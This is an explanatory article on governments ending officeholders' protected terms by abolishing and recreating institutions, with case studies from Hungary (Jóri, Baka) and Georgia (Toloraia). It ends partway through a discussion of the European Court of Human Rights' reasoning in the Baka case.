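# Abolishing and recreating an institution to cut short its officeholders' terms

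## How closing an office ends a protected term

Refounding means abolishing a public body and then creating another that does substantially the same work. This successor body takes over the tasks, files, staff or assets of the first. Most refoundings are routine administrative reform. Some have also put the heads of the old body out of office years before their terms ended, although nobody had dismissed them under the rules that protected them. Disputes of this kind have arisen in Hungary, Georgia, Ukraine, Spain, South Korea, Poland, Slovakia, the United States, Australia and the Philippines, over courts, data protection supervisors, market regulators and public broadcasters, among others.

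### Fixed terms and removal for cause

The head of an ordinary government department usually stays only as long as the minister or the cabinet wants. Judges and many regulators and supervisors sometimes have to make decisions that the government dislikes, so legislatures give them a fixed term, set in advance by law, and allow removal only for cause, which means on a ground listed in the law and through a set procedure. The limit on removal prevents a minister from ending the term early at will, and the end date prevents the official from holding the post for life.

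Fixed terms with limited grounds for dismissal are common. In the *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009), a survey of 175 regulatory agencies in 88 countries, the typical regulator had a head and board members with renewable five-year terms who could be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to their decisions. The lists of permitted grounds are short. American statutes usually specify "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). For judges, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets a stricter standard in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), which requires a serious breach of disciplinary or criminal provisions or an inability to do the job. Neither list includes disagreement with the government.

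Energy regulation shows why states accept this limit on themselves. A government may own the grid company or a power station, and it answers to voters who want low bills. The Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER), an association of national regulators, wrote in *Safeguarding the independence of regulators* (2016) that states created regulators partly to shield market decisions from commercial and political interests, and it compared regulators to referees. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds that handing a sector to an independent body signals a commitment to goals that outlast the political cycle. In its member countries, 87 percent of energy regulators are independent, compared with half of air transport regulators.

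The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) describes the danger that, without protection against arbitrary dismissal, a government could respond to an unpopular decision by replacing the official who made it. The power to end a term can do harm even if it is never used, because an official who knows the government has it has a reason to please the government. The EU's highest court called this effect "prior compliance" when it ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (2014).

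### Where the protection stops

A removal clause binds whoever has the power to dismiss the official, usually a president, a minister or a cabinet, but it does not ordinarily bind the legislature that wrote it. In many countries the law that creates a regulator is an ordinary statute, which a later majority can repeal by the same kind of vote that passed it. Abolishing the office ends the official's term without anyone having to allege misconduct, give the official a hearing or defend a finding in court.

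Higher-ranking law can close part of this gap. If the constitution creates the office, an ordinary majority cannot abolish it, and a treaty or a rule of EU law may limit what a national parliament can do to a particular authority. The Venice Commission therefore asks whether the constitution guarantees the independence of bodies that monitor human rights and elections. Most regulators are protected by lower-ranking law.

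All the regulators that answered CEER's survey reported statutory provisions that clearly set out when a head or board member could lose the post. Regulators in two countries nevertheless reported terms that had ended early because the underlying legislation had changed. CEER does not name the two countries, and it warned that its data were a snapshot and needed careful reading, so the figure does not measure how often this happens. The survey does show that even where the law lists every ground for dismissal, a term can end early for a reason not on the list.

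In the United States, the president's power to dismiss officials is separate from Congress's power to reorganise agencies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that for-cause protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional, and it overruled the 1935 precedent on which such protection rested. On the same day it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. The Court's reasoning concerned the president's removal power, and the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still abolish agencies, reorganise them, or break them up and hand their powers to others. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will gains little from closing their agency, so abolishing and recreating an agency matters most where its officeholders are still protected from dismissal.

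A government also needs votes in the legislature to repeal a founding law, and these are hard to get without a majority. The method therefore suits parliamentary systems in which one party or coalition controls both the government and the legislature.

### The steps of a refounding

A refounding by statute usually has four parts, often within a single act.

The legislature first repeals the law, or section of a law, that created the old body, and sets the date on which the body ceases to exist.

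The transitional provision comes next and matters most to the officeholder, because it settles what happens to existing officeholders, staff, files and cases. It may state that the officeholder's mandate ends on a given day. It may instead provide for the staff, pending cases and property but omit the officeholder, which has the same effect because a mandate to lead a body that no longer exists confers nothing.

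The tasks, files and staff then move to the successor. The official notes to the British *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) describe a thorough transfer of this kind, from the Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, to a new body called the Information Commission. One section creates the Commission, another abolishes the Commissioner's office, and a third transfers the functions and requires references to the Commissioner in other laws and documents to be read as references to the Commission, so far as appropriate. A fourth lets the minister move property, rights and liabilities, including those under employment contracts. Very little changes under these provisions for a company with a case before the regulator.

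The last step is to appoint new officeholders under the successor institution's law, which sets its own rules on who nominates them, who appoints them and how long they serve. Their terms are often longer than the old ones.

Suppose a country has a Water Tariff Office, whose president began a six-year term on 1 January 2022. The law allows her removal only for incapacity or serious misconduct. In the spring of 2024 she refuses to cut water prices before an election. On 15 October parliament passes an act that repeals the Office's founding law with effect from 31 December 2024 and creates a National Water Authority from the next day. The act moves all 140 employees, the open cases and the building to the Authority, but does not mention the president. The government appoints someone else to lead the Authority for nine years, until the end of 2033. The president loses the last three years of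 her term, although no one has accused her of incapacity or misconduct.

The act could have included the sentence "The president of the Office shall lead the Authority for the remainder of her term." This would have changed the outcome, and every organisational change in the act could still have gone ahead.

### Five forms

Refoundings differ in what becomes of the old body:

- Replacement: the legislature closes one body and sets up a new one in the same field, as in the water example.
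- Merger: two or more bodies become one, which needs a single head and a single board, so that some of the old seats disappear.
- Splitting: the tasks of one body go to several new ones, and its head has a claim to none of them.
- Renaming: the work stays as it was under a new title, and the authorities treat the mandate as belonging to the old title.
- Liquidation under company law: where the public body is a company that the state owns, the state as shareholder opens a winding-up, and a liquidator takes over from the board while the company may go on operating.

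Liquidation differs most from the sequence above because the shareholder's decision can remove the board even if no founding statute is repealed. A merger gives the reformer the best excuse for removing an officeholder, since two presidents cannot both chair the merged institution's board.

### Why reorganisation cannot simply stop

Refounding uses a power that legislatures need, because tasks change, agencies overlap, and some designs turn out badly. If a fixed term could block every closure, a single appointment would keep an office open until the term ran out, and a board with staggered terms could never be closed, because some member's term would always be running. The Venice Commission, which supports secure tenure, accepts that judicial reforms can be necessary to repair a system's flaws, provided that they respect the rule of law. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary violates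 EU law on ending data protection ombudsman's contract*, Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the EU court in the Hungarian case, likewise said that states may rearrange their institutions but may not sacrifice an authority's independence in doing so.

Most reorganisations are not aimed at a particular officeholder. The British reform is a clear example. Its text shows an organisational purpose, because it replaced a corporation sole, a legal person consisting of one officeholder, with a corporate body. Under the law, the incumbent Information Commissioner also became the first chair of the new Commission on 20 August 2025. A later regulation let him keep his pension arrangements for as long as he holds that post, according to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

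CEER recommends that when a legislature changes the part of the law that concerns a regulator's head or board, those in office complete their terms before the change takes effect. This may delay the change for years. The Venice Commission accepted such a delay when it advised Georgia on its High Council of Justice, the body that shields judges there from political influence. It found the council's composition unsatisfactory but still recommended that the members serve out their mandates, because removing them all would set a precedent for any incoming government that disliked the existing council, according to Civil.ge's *Venice Commission's Recommendations on Judicial Council Reform*.

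The argument from precedent is weakest where an earlier government has already filled an institution with its own people. Letting them finish their terms preserves the damage, and a new majority may reasonably say that removing them repairs the institution's independence. The Venice Commission's 2025 checklist allows exceptions to the principle that judges are irremovable if they meet a pressing need and are proportionate, and it calls for judicial review for each judge affected. It also repeats the warning that radical measures may give a future majority arguments for doing the same. How bad an institution has to be before its members lose the protection of their terms is a matter of judgment, and the majority making that judgment usually stands to gain from removing them.

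### Four questions for each case

The text of a statute seldom shows the motive behind it, and an act written to save money can have the same clauses as one written to remove a particular person. Courts in several countries have therefore developed tests for genuine abolition, which means closing an office for a real organisational reason and ending or substantially changing its work. Four questions can help people outside court make much the same assessment.

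One way to judge a closure is to check whether the office's work continued. If the state has really stopped doing that work, the official has lost a post that no one else has gained. If the same staff go on handling the same cases, the office was closed for some other reason, which may be a good one. The British data protection regulator's work also continued, so continuity alone cannot show whether a closure was meant to remove the official.

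Was there a transitional provision for the incumbents? The law may give them a seat in the successor body for the rest of their term, offer them compensation or a right to apply, say nothing about them, or expressly end their terms. This is perhaps the most revealing of the four questions, because a reformer whose aim is purely organisational can usually keep the incumbents without much difficulty. Mergers are the exception, since several incumbents may be competing for one post, and it then helps to know how the law chose between them.

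A majority that closes a body and fills the new one by itself benefits both from removing the old officeholders and from installing allies whose terms may outlast the next election. An independent selection panel would weaken that incentive, but the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* finds that such panels are involved in nominations for only 46 percent of regulators, on average across sectors.

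A court may order reinstatement, award money, declare that the state broke the law, or find nothing wrong. How quickly it rules matters as much as what it decides. If the president of the invented Water Tariff Office won her case in the summer of 2027, she would have about six months of her term left. Her successor would have more than six years left, with the same protection against early removal that she had. A court could put her back only by cutting his term short.

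## Data protection supervisors replaced in Hungary and Georgia

The leading European judgment on refounding concerns András Jóri, Hungary's data protection supervisor until the last day of 2011. EU law requires every member state, including Hungary, to have an independent data protection authority, and the EU's highest court held that Hungary had broken that law by ending his term early. Ten years after Jóri lost his post, Georgia, which is not an EU member, closed the office of its State Inspector, Londa Toloraia, who supervised data protection and also investigated crimes by the police. She won part of her case in Georgia's constitutional court. Neither official later led a successor body.

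### How Hungary ended Jóri's term

Jóri took office on 29 September 2008. Parliament had elected him to a six-year term, which should have run until the end of September 2014. A 1993 statute allowed parliament to remove him sooner on only a few grounds, including a conflict of interest, an inability to do the job for more than 90 days, a deliberately false declaration of assets and a crime established by a final judgment. Removal on any of these grounds required a two-thirds majority.

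Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic ally won more than two thirds of the seats in the 2010 election. That majority was large enough to remove Jóri under the 1993 statute, but the parties would first have had to establish one of the statute's grounds for removal. It was also large enough to replace the constitution, and a constitutional provision could end his term without any such grounds. In 2011 the parties adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which came into force on 1 January 2012.

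The Court of Justice of the European Union described the steps in its judgment. Article 16 of the Fundamental Law's transitional provisions, which were part of the constitution, ended the incumbent's term when the Fundamental Law came into force. An ordinary act of 2011 repealed the old data protection law and replaced the Supervisor with a National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH in Hungarian). The same act required NAIH to handle the files Jóri had opened. It also required the prime minister to propose NAIH's first head before 15 November 2011, when Jóri still had more than six weeks in office. The president of the republic appointed Attila Péterfalvi to the post for nine years from 1 January 2012.

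Parliament had elected the old supervisor. Under the reform, the president appoints the head of NAIH on the prime minister's recommendation, for a term longer than two full parliamentary terms.

People disagreed about the motive. The Hungarian lawyer Andrea Soos notes in *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules* that the reform followed Jóri's high-profile investigations into the government's handling of data, and that the opposition party LMP called his removal "a political revenge". But Péterfalvi, his replacement, had held Jóri's post from 2001 to 2007 (NAIH 2015), and has attributed his 2012 appointment to his professional record.

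### Hungary's defence

The European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, wrote to Hungary on 17 January 2012. It objected to Jóri's removal and said the new act offered too many ways to end the term of NAIH's head. Hungary amended the act on that point within three months, which gave Péterfalvi better protection against early removal, but it continued to defend removing Jóri. The Commission sued Hungary in June.

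The EU's 1995 data protection directive required supervisory authorities to act "with complete independence in exercising the functions entrusted to them". Hungary's main argument was that these words forbid anyone to instruct an authority or interfere in its decisions, but give no particular person a right to exercise its functions. Jóri had been free from instructions until 31 December and Péterfalvi was free from them the next day, so on this reading Hungary had never lacked an independent authority.

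The directive also let each state decide the structure of its authority and the length of its head's term. Hungary argued that if a state may choose between a single commissioner and an administrative authority, it may also replace the officeholder when it moves from one to the other. The body that adopted the constitution had made this choice, and no ordinary statute could have provided otherwise.

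Jóri's position seemed to help the government, because he had disagreed with the new model and, according to Hungary, had said he would not accept an appointment to head the new authority. Hungary thought it unreasonable to expect the state to give him the post automatically.

Hungary also responded to the claim that a threat to an official's tenure distorts the official's decisions. It argued that an official who hopes for a second term or another public post also has a reason to please politicians, so if the directive banned every such incentive, it would have to ban reappointment too. The Court never answered this argument directly. One possible answer is that a decision on reappointment comes at a known date, whereas a government that can close an office can respond at once to any decision it dislikes. This answer is incomplete, because an official near the end of a renewable term still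 has good reason to avoid offending whoever decides on the next one.

Hungary's last argument was that the only way to undo the removal was to revoke Péterfalvi's appointment and put Jóri in his place, which would cut short another supervisor's fixed term and repeat the alleged offence. Hungary said this would also cast doubt on everything Péterfalvi had decided since January 2012. It concluded that the Court should not hear the case, since no one could comply with a judgment against Hungary. The Court replied that how a state complies is a question for after the judgment, and that a state cannot rely on its own constitution to escape its duties under EU law.

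### The Court's reasoning

Fifteen judges, sitting as the Grand Chamber at Hungary's request, ruled on 8 April 2014. Their reasoning on the main question is in paragraphs 52 to 61 of the judgment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union first considered Hungary's definition of independence as freedom from instructions. It agreed that this freedom is essential, but held in paragraph 52 that it is not enough, because outsiders can influence an authority without instructing it. In earlier cases against Germany and Austria, the Court had decided that the mere risk of political influence over a supervisor's decisions is enough to hinder independent work. In paragraph 53 it repeated the two reasons from those cases, the danger of prior compliance and the need for an authority that guards the right to private life to remain above all suspicion of partiality.

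Paragraph 54 applies this to tenure. If a state could make a supervisor leave early in breach of its own safeguards, the supervisor would work under that threat for the whole term. A supervisor deciding whether to fine a ministry might settle for a warning even if the minister never called, and no outsider could later prove why. Steve Peers, a scholar of EU law, adds that such an official may also worry about finding work afterwards. The government may refuse to employ someone it has removed, and private firms may think it unwise to hire someone out of favour.

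In the same paragraph the Court held that restructuring does not remove the danger. A supervisor who fears losing office early has the same reason to comply whether the threat is dismissal or reorganisation. This is the most important step in the reasoning for refounding, because it means a legislature cannot defend itself by saying that it closed an office and dismissed nobody.

The Court therefore held in paragraph 55 that a state must let a data protection authority serve its full term, unless it ends the term early under the rules and safeguards already in its legislation. In paragraph 56, the Court supported this rule by comparison with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. EU law let the Supervisor's duties end early only in strictly limited circumstances.

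Hungarian law listed the circumstances in which Jóri could lose office, and the parties agreed that none of them had applied. The Court found in paragraph 58 that he had not officially resigned either. This also undercut the argument that he did not want to lead NAIH, since declining a future post does not amount to resigning from a current one. The Court concluded in paragraph 59 that Hungary had breached the safeguards that protected his term and thereby compromised his independence.

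The Court held in paragraph 60 that Hungary was free to change its institutional model but had to let the supervisor finish his term. In paragraph 61, it explained why a new model could not justify removing him. Jóri's office and NAIH had essentially identical tasks, which the directive determined, and the transfer of files showed the continuity between them. Hungary had provided no transitional measures that would have let him serve out his term.

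Such measures were not hard to devise. Parliament could have delayed NAIH's start until October 2014, or offered to let Jóri lead it until then. If he had refused a formal offer in writing, Hungary would have had a much better argument, since the Commission relied on the lack of proof that he had waived his right to finish his term.

The Court reached its result without considering why Hungary had removed Jóri. This makes the rule much easier to use, because nobody has to prove a retaliatory motive, which governments seldom record. Leaving motive aside also kept the Court out of Hungarian politics. Peers observes that the judgment does not mention wider concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and he doubts that its timing, two days after a parliamentary election, was a coincidence.

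The test of identical tasks was unusually easy to apply here because EU law requires each member state to have a data protection authority, so Hungary could not have ended the work. A lottery commission's tasks, by contrast, can end if the state abolishes the lottery. In 2016 the Court decided a Spanish case about whether the same reasoning covered regulators in other fields.

### No return for Jóri

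Hungary had asked the Court to declare that its judgment did not affect Péterfalvi's term. The Court can limit the temporal effect of a ruling, but only exceptionally, where legal certainty requires it. Hungary argued that the issue was new and that its new act met the directive's requirements. The Court refused the request in paragraphs 64 and 65. It found the phrase "with complete independence" clear in itself, and it had already interpreted the phrase in the German case in 2010, more than a year before Hungary removed Jóri. It held that Hungary could not reasonably have believed after that ruling that EU law allowed the removal.

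Soos concluded that the refusal implied Jóri's reinstatement, but the Court did not order it. In an action of this kind, the Court only declares that a state has failed to fulfil its obligations, and the state must then choose how to comply. According to the press release *By prematurely bringing to an end the term served* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014), the state must comply without delay, and the Commission may bring another action seeking financial penalties if it thinks the state has not done so. Hungary's justice ministry said it was studying the judgment.

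By then Jóri had been out of office for 27 months and had less than six months of his term left, and he did not return. Péterfalvi served his full nine years, and in 2020 he received another nine-year appointment, according to HírTv's *Erre hívta fel a figyelmet Péterfalvi Attila* (2026). If he completes it, he will have led NAIH for 18 years, compared with Jóri's three years and three months as commissioner. In his October 2026 memoir, *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* ("The last days of the data protection commissioner"), Jóri describes himself as the last person to hold the old office.

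Compensation could have covered Jóri's lost salary, but it could not have changed who had supervised the government's use of personal data in the meantime. After the ruling, three Hungarian civil rights organisations made a similar point in HCLU's *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*. They argued that the state had wronged both Jóri and everyone whose data the authority protects, and that people should judge each of NAIH's decisions with the authority's origin in mind.

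NAIH has worked as an ordinary regulator whose decisions courts uphold. Portfolio's *Félmillió magyar adatai kerültek veszélybe, röpködnek a milliós bírságok* (2026) reports that one of NAIH's department heads told its annual conference in November 2026 that a court had upheld, on every essential point, a decision to fine an airline 80 million forints. A successor body that began with an unlawful removal can become hard to undo because so many people depend on its decisions.

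### Supervisors' terms under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018, puts part of this protection into EU law. Article 54 requires each state to set by law a term of at least four years for its supervisors. Some of the first appointments after May 2016 could be shorter so that states could stagger the terms. Under Article 53, a supervisor's duties end when the term expires or on resignation or compulsory retirement. A state may dismiss a supervisor only for serious misconduct or if the supervisor no longer meets the conditions required for the duties. The grounds closely follow those that already applied to the European Data Protection Supervisor and that the Court had used as its comparison in 2014.

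Neither article mentions closing or restructuring an authority. The 2014 judgment still matters on that point, because the GDPR kept the requirement of complete independence that the Court had interpreted. The change from a directive to a regulation may also help. A regulation applies directly in national courts, so a supervisor who loses office can in principle rely on it there without waiting for the Commission to sue.

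Péterfalvi became the most prominent person to benefit from the judgment. After the April 2026 election brought Péter Magyar's Tisza party to power, Magyar said that Péterfalvi had to leave office, partly because he had drunk champagne with Orbán. Péterfalvi denied ever doing so and refused to resign. According to 24.hu's *Péterfalvi* (2026), he replied that EU law requires his complete independence and forbids him even to negotiate an early departure under political pressure.

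In May he told Mandiner, in *Jogszerűen nem tud elmozdítani a székemből Magyar Péter* (2026), that the ruling on Jóri's removal made it impossible to remove him lawfully before 2029, even by amending the constitution. He said the one relevant ground remaining was a false declaration of assets, which a court would first have to confirm in a final judgment. He also found it comical that the new government wanted to remove the head of an authority that was investigating a matter concerning it. Jóri's supporters had made much the same complaint in 2011.

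Péterfalvi's reading is broadly right, although the Court did not forbid reform. Hungary could redesign NAIH now if it let him finish his term. A new majority may find that hard to accept because he owes his post to an unlawful removal, but the rule protects him as it should have protected Jóri. If it protected only supervisors whose appointments had no such flaw, each new majority would have a reason to find fault with the last one's appointments.

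He was still in office on 24 November 2026, when Portfolio reported on the conference. The judgment may not be the only reason. In the May interview, Péterfalvi doubted that the government could openly defy EU law and still recover the EU funds that Hungary had lost access to over the rule of law. That money gave the government a strong reason for caution.

In the same months, the Hungarian government was considering whether to close another regulator, the Supervisory Authority for Regulatory Affairs, which oversees tobacco shops, bailiffs and mining, among other things. The government asked the justice minister for a report, which proposed to end the authority's independent status from January 2027, take away its power to issue regulations and place it under government control. The authority's president, László Nagy, resigned in October, according to Portfolio's *Lemondott a Szabályozott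 Tevékenységek Felügyeleti Hatósága elnöke* (2026). He said the changes would make it an entirely different organisation from the one he had agreed to lead. The GDPR's protection did not apply to him because it covers only data protection supervisors.

### Georgia divides an office in two

Georgia's State Inspector's Service began work on 1 November 2019. It took over data protection from an earlier inspectorate and also had to investigate torture, ill-treatment and certain other crimes by police officers and officials. UN and Council of Europe bodies had recommended an independent investigator, and the European Court of Human Rights had repeatedly found Georgia's own investigations ineffective, as ODIHR set out in its *Opinion on the Legislative Amendments on the State Inspector’s Service of Georgia* (2022). ODIHR is the human rights office of the OSCE, a security organisation to which Georgia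 belongs. Parliament elected Toloraia as State Inspector in 2019 for a six-year term ending on 3 July 2025.

On 27 December 2021 Parliament began to consider a bill to close the Service, and it adopted the bill in three readings by 30 December. The vote was 81 to 7, according to Georgia Today's *Concerns Continue to Be Raised over Abolishment of State Inspector’s Service*. On 1 March 2022 two bodies replaced the Service. The Special Investigation Service took over the criminal investigations, and the Personal Data Protection Service took over data protection. The law gave Toloraia and her deputies no place in either body and ended their terms, hers three years and four months early.

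The ruling party, Georgian Dream, had a reasonable case for the division. Criminal investigators collect large amounts of personal data, and a data protection supervisor checks whether they do so lawfully, so an agency with both tasks supervises itself. When ODIHR criticised the law, Anri Okhanashvili, chair of parliament's legal committee, objected that its opinion had ignored this conflict, according to Rustavi 2's *Anri Okhanashvili demands disclosure of questions sent to OSCE / ODIHR*. Parliament also told the constitutional court that it wanted more effective institutions and wider powers to supervise data processing during investigations. The Social Justice Center, a critical Georgian organisation, allowed in *The dissolution of the Special Investigation Service* that dividing the two mandates may have been justified.

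None of this explains why Toloraia had to leave. Unlike a merger, the split left Georgia with extra posts to fill at two new agencies, and she had experience of both agencies' tasks. She and the Public Defender, Georgia's human rights ombudsman, pointed out in court that the required qualifications had not changed and that she met them all. At a briefing when the bill came before parliament, she called it a punishment for her staff's independence, according to JAMnews' *Not a reform, but punishment for independence*.

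ODIHR accepted that countries sometimes need to reorganise independent bodies, but it objected to the speed of the reform and the lack of consultation. It warned that the law could set a troubling precedent for bypassing the procedures that protect the heads of such bodies. It recommended that Georgia suspend the reform or at least let Toloraia and her deputies finish their terms, which is close to what the EU court had required of Hungary. The UN in Georgia said that the removal sent "a chilling signal to independent human rights institutions", according to JAMnews' *UN expresses concern over the abolition of the State Inspector Service*. This resembles the concern about prior compliance, except that the pressure falls on officials in other institutions.

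ODIHR could only make recommendations. It published its opinion on 18 February 2022, eleven days before the Service closed, and the government went ahead with the closure. The European Commission had taken Hungary to the EU's court but could not do the same with Georgia.

### A post or fair compensation

Toloraia challenged the law in the Constitutional Court under Article 25 of the constitution, which protects the right to hold public office, and asked the judges to suspend the law while they considered her claim. They refused on 28 February 2022, the day before the Service closed, because they saw no risk of "irreparable damage", Civil.ge's *Constitutional Court OKs Dissolution of State Inspector’s Service* reported. The panel split three to one, according to GYLA, an association of Georgian lawyers, with Judge Giorgi Kverenchkhiladze in favour of suspending the law.

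The refusal allowed the new agencies to open and appoint their own heads. A suspension would have kept Toloraia in her post until the judgment, so no one would have had to decide whether to remove someone else to reinstate her.

The judgment came on 17 November 2022, with more than two and a half years of Toloraia's term left. The court agreed with parliament that closing one agency and creating two fell within parliament's discretion. It also accepted that the reform served to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Civil.ge's *Constitutional Court Partially Satisfies Former State Inspector’s Complaint*. But it found that dismissing Toloraia and her deputies without an equivalent position or fair compensation violated the constitution. The Constitutional Court of Georgia (2022) stressed in its summary that they had lost their posts without any misconduct or failure in their work. Parliament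 could have offered Toloraia the leadership of the Personal Data Protection Service and her deputies equivalent posts there.

The Georgian ruling gave Toloraia weaker protection than Jóri had under EU law. The EU court's rule protects the public's interest in an independent supervisor, so Hungary could not have made Jóri's removal lawful by paying him. The Georgian court applied a personal right of Toloraia's, and a payment can compensate a person for losing a job. One passage of the summary treats compensation as a fallback where an appointment is impossible, but the conclusion presents the two as alternatives. A government that wanted to remove a supervisor could therefore satisfy the court by closing the office and paying compensation. Three years of one official's salary is a small expense for a state.

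Kverenchkhiladze also dissented from the judgment. He thought the court should have considered the overriding public interest in having the inspector and her deputies serve their full terms, and should have upheld the entire complaint. His approach would have brought Georgian law close to the rule in Jóri's case.

The ruling did not return Toloraia to office. On 30 June 2025, three days before Toloraia's term would have ended, Lela Janashvili, as head of the Personal Data Protection Service, presented its annual report to parliament (Parliament of Georgia, *The Committees jointly heard the Activity Report for 2024*, 2025). Toloraia had announced in January 2022 that she planned to go to the European Court of Human Rights (Front News, *State Inspector to address constitutional court, European Court, as agency abolished*). A former president of Hungary's Supreme Court had won a case there in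 2016 about the early end of his term.

### What became of the successor bodies

The Special Investigation Service lasted three years and four months. Parliament abolished it from 1 July 2025 and gave its work to the Prosecutor's Office, which had done that work before Georgia created an independent investigator. The bill's sponsors cited the quality of investigations and claimed that the constitution itself must define the status of any independent body. The Social Justice Center found both reasons unconvincing. The sponsors had not identified any weakness in the investigations, and the law offered the Service's staff equivalent jobs at the Prosecutor's Office, so many of them could continue the same kind of work. Nobody had raised the constitutional objection when parliament set up the State Inspector's Service in 2018 or its successor.

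In June 2025 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, which oversees compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, had urged Georgia to keep the Service, even though it criticised the investigations. Hundreds of people had reported police violence during the 2024 protests, but according to the Social Justice Center the Service had not established responsibility in a single case. The United Kingdom imposed sanctions on its head, Karlo Katsitadze, over the failure to investigate. He made no public comment on the closure of his agency, whereas Toloraia had challenged the closure of hers in court.

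The evidence does not establish that this was prior compliance, although the Service's staff knew what had happened to its predecessor. Direct pressure, or choosing a head who was loyal from the start, would have produced the same record, and the Social Justice Center mentions political pressure only as a possibility.

The Center had also cited the Personal Data Protection Service as proof that an independent agency could work without a place in the constitution. On 17 December 2025 parliament voted 78 to 1 to abolish that agency as well, along with the Anti-Corruption Bureau, and to transfer both bodies' functions to the State Audit Office from 2 March 2026 (Parliament of Georgia, *The Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Personal Data Protection Service to be annulled*, 2025). The deputy auditor general confirmed in May 2026 that the Audit Office had held the powers since that date (Parliament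 of Georgia, *The Budget and Finance Committee Reviewed the State Audit Office’s 2027 Budget*, 2026).

The tasks that Toloraia once combined have therefore moved as follows:

| Period | Data protection | Crimes by police and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2019 | Personal Data Protection Inspector's Office | Prosecutor's Office |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | State Inspector's Service | State Inspector's Service |
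| March 2022 to June 2025 | Personal Data Protection Service | Special Investigation Service |
| July 2025 to 1 March 2026 | Personal Data Protection Service | Prosecutor's Office |
| Since 2 March 2026 | State Audit Office | Prosecutor's Office |

Parliament's speaker, Shalva Papuashvili, defended the latest move on grounds of cost and independence in InterPressNews' *The Anti-Corruption Bureau, the Personal Data Protection Service, and the Business Ombudsman*. He said the whole package, which also closed the Business Ombudsman's office, would save about 20 million lari a year, and that the Audit Office, as a constitutional body, is much more independent than the agency it replaced. The constitution protects the Audit Office from closure by an ordinary majority. But parliament gave it the data protection powers by ordinary law, and another such law could remove them without affecting the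 auditor general's term.

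## Supreme courts renamed in Hungary and Ukraine

The transitional provisions that ended András Jóri's term also removed András Baka as president of Hungary's Supreme Court. On 1 January 2012 the court took its historical Hungarian name, the Kúria. Baka stayed on as head of one of its civil divisions, but another judge took over the presidency three and a half years before Baka's term was due to end. Ukraine went further in 2016 by creating a new Supreme Court and making the judges of the old one compete for seats.

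EU law specifically protected Jóri's office, but Baka had to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading judgment on his removal is *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016), from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the Convention. The Convention protects individuals and does not include a right to hold public office, so Baka had to show that his removal violated some other right.

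### Baka's criticism and his removal

The Hungarian parliament elected Baka president of the Supreme Court on 22 June 2009 for a six-year term. He had been a judge of the European Court of Human Rights for 17 years and of the Budapest Court of Appeal for more than a year. He also became president of the National Council of Justice, which ran the courts. The law required the council's president to give an opinion on bills that affected the judiciary.

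Many such bills followed after Fidesz and its ally won their two-thirds majority in 2010. Baka objected to one that annulled convictions from the 2006 riots, because he thought it interfered with judges' freedom to assess evidence. He also objected to lowering judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which would force out 274 judges, about a tenth of the total, in 2012. In August 2011 he challenged a law on court procedure before the Constitutional Court, which no president of the Supreme Court had done before, and he won that December. On 3 November 2011 he told parliament that the president of a planned National Judicial Office would have "excessive" powers, including appointing judges and choosing which court heard a case.

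The government had said several times that he would keep his post. The main events of 2011 were as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | Gergely Gulyás, a Fidesz member of parliament, says on the radio that the court's president will stay and only its name will change |
| 6 July | The government assures the Venice Commission that it will not use transitional provisions to end terms unduly |
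| 19 October | The state secretary for justice says the courts bill gives no legal ground for replacing the chief justice |
| 3 November | Baka criticises the bill in parliament |
| 9 November | An amendment adds a new eligibility rule for the Kúria's president |
| 19 to 23 November | Members of parliament propose ending Baka's term |
| 13 December | Parliament elects Péter Darák president of the Kúria |
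| 30 December | Parliament adopts the transitional provisions |

On 19 November, Gulyás submitted the bill requiring parliament to elect a president of the Kúria by the end of the year. A transitional provision in the courts bill let court presidents and other judges in management posts finish their terms, but the amendment of 23 November excluded the president and vice-president of the Supreme Court.

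The eligibility rule required at least five years' service as a judge in Hungary and did not count time at an international court. Baka had been a judge for about 20 years, but fewer than five of them had been in Hungary. The government said the rule would take politics out of the selection, and that service on an international court was not equivalent to service at home. The Venice Commission found that the rule was worded generally but in effect targeted one person. It noted that Hungarian law elsewhere treated a judge's long secondment abroad as time served at home. Hungary had said that Jóri did not want the successor post, but it could not say the same of Baka, because its own law excluded him.

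Parliament also repealed the law that gave former presidents of the Supreme Court a pension supplement for life. Those who had already reached retirement age could still claim it, but Baka, born in 1952, was too young.

### A removal that no Hungarian court could review

Article 6 of the Convention gives everyone the right to a fair hearing before a tribunal in a dispute over their civil rights, provided the right in dispute is at least arguable under national law. Under the Hungarian act of 1997, a court president's term could end early only by agreement, by resignation, by dismissal for incompetence as a manager, or if the president stopped being a judge. A dismissed president could challenge the decision before a special tribunal within 15 days. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that Baka had an arguable right to serve his term, and that the new law could not remove that right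 retrospectively because the law was itself in dispute.

Hungary then relied on a test from a 2007 Finnish case, *Vilho Eskelinen*. Under that test, a state can keep a public servant's employment dispute out of Article 6 only if national law expressly excludes that post or category of staff from access to a court and the exclusion rests on objective grounds in the state's interest. Hungary argued that everyone knew courts could not review a constitutional provision, so it was unreasonable to expect parliament to say so expressly.

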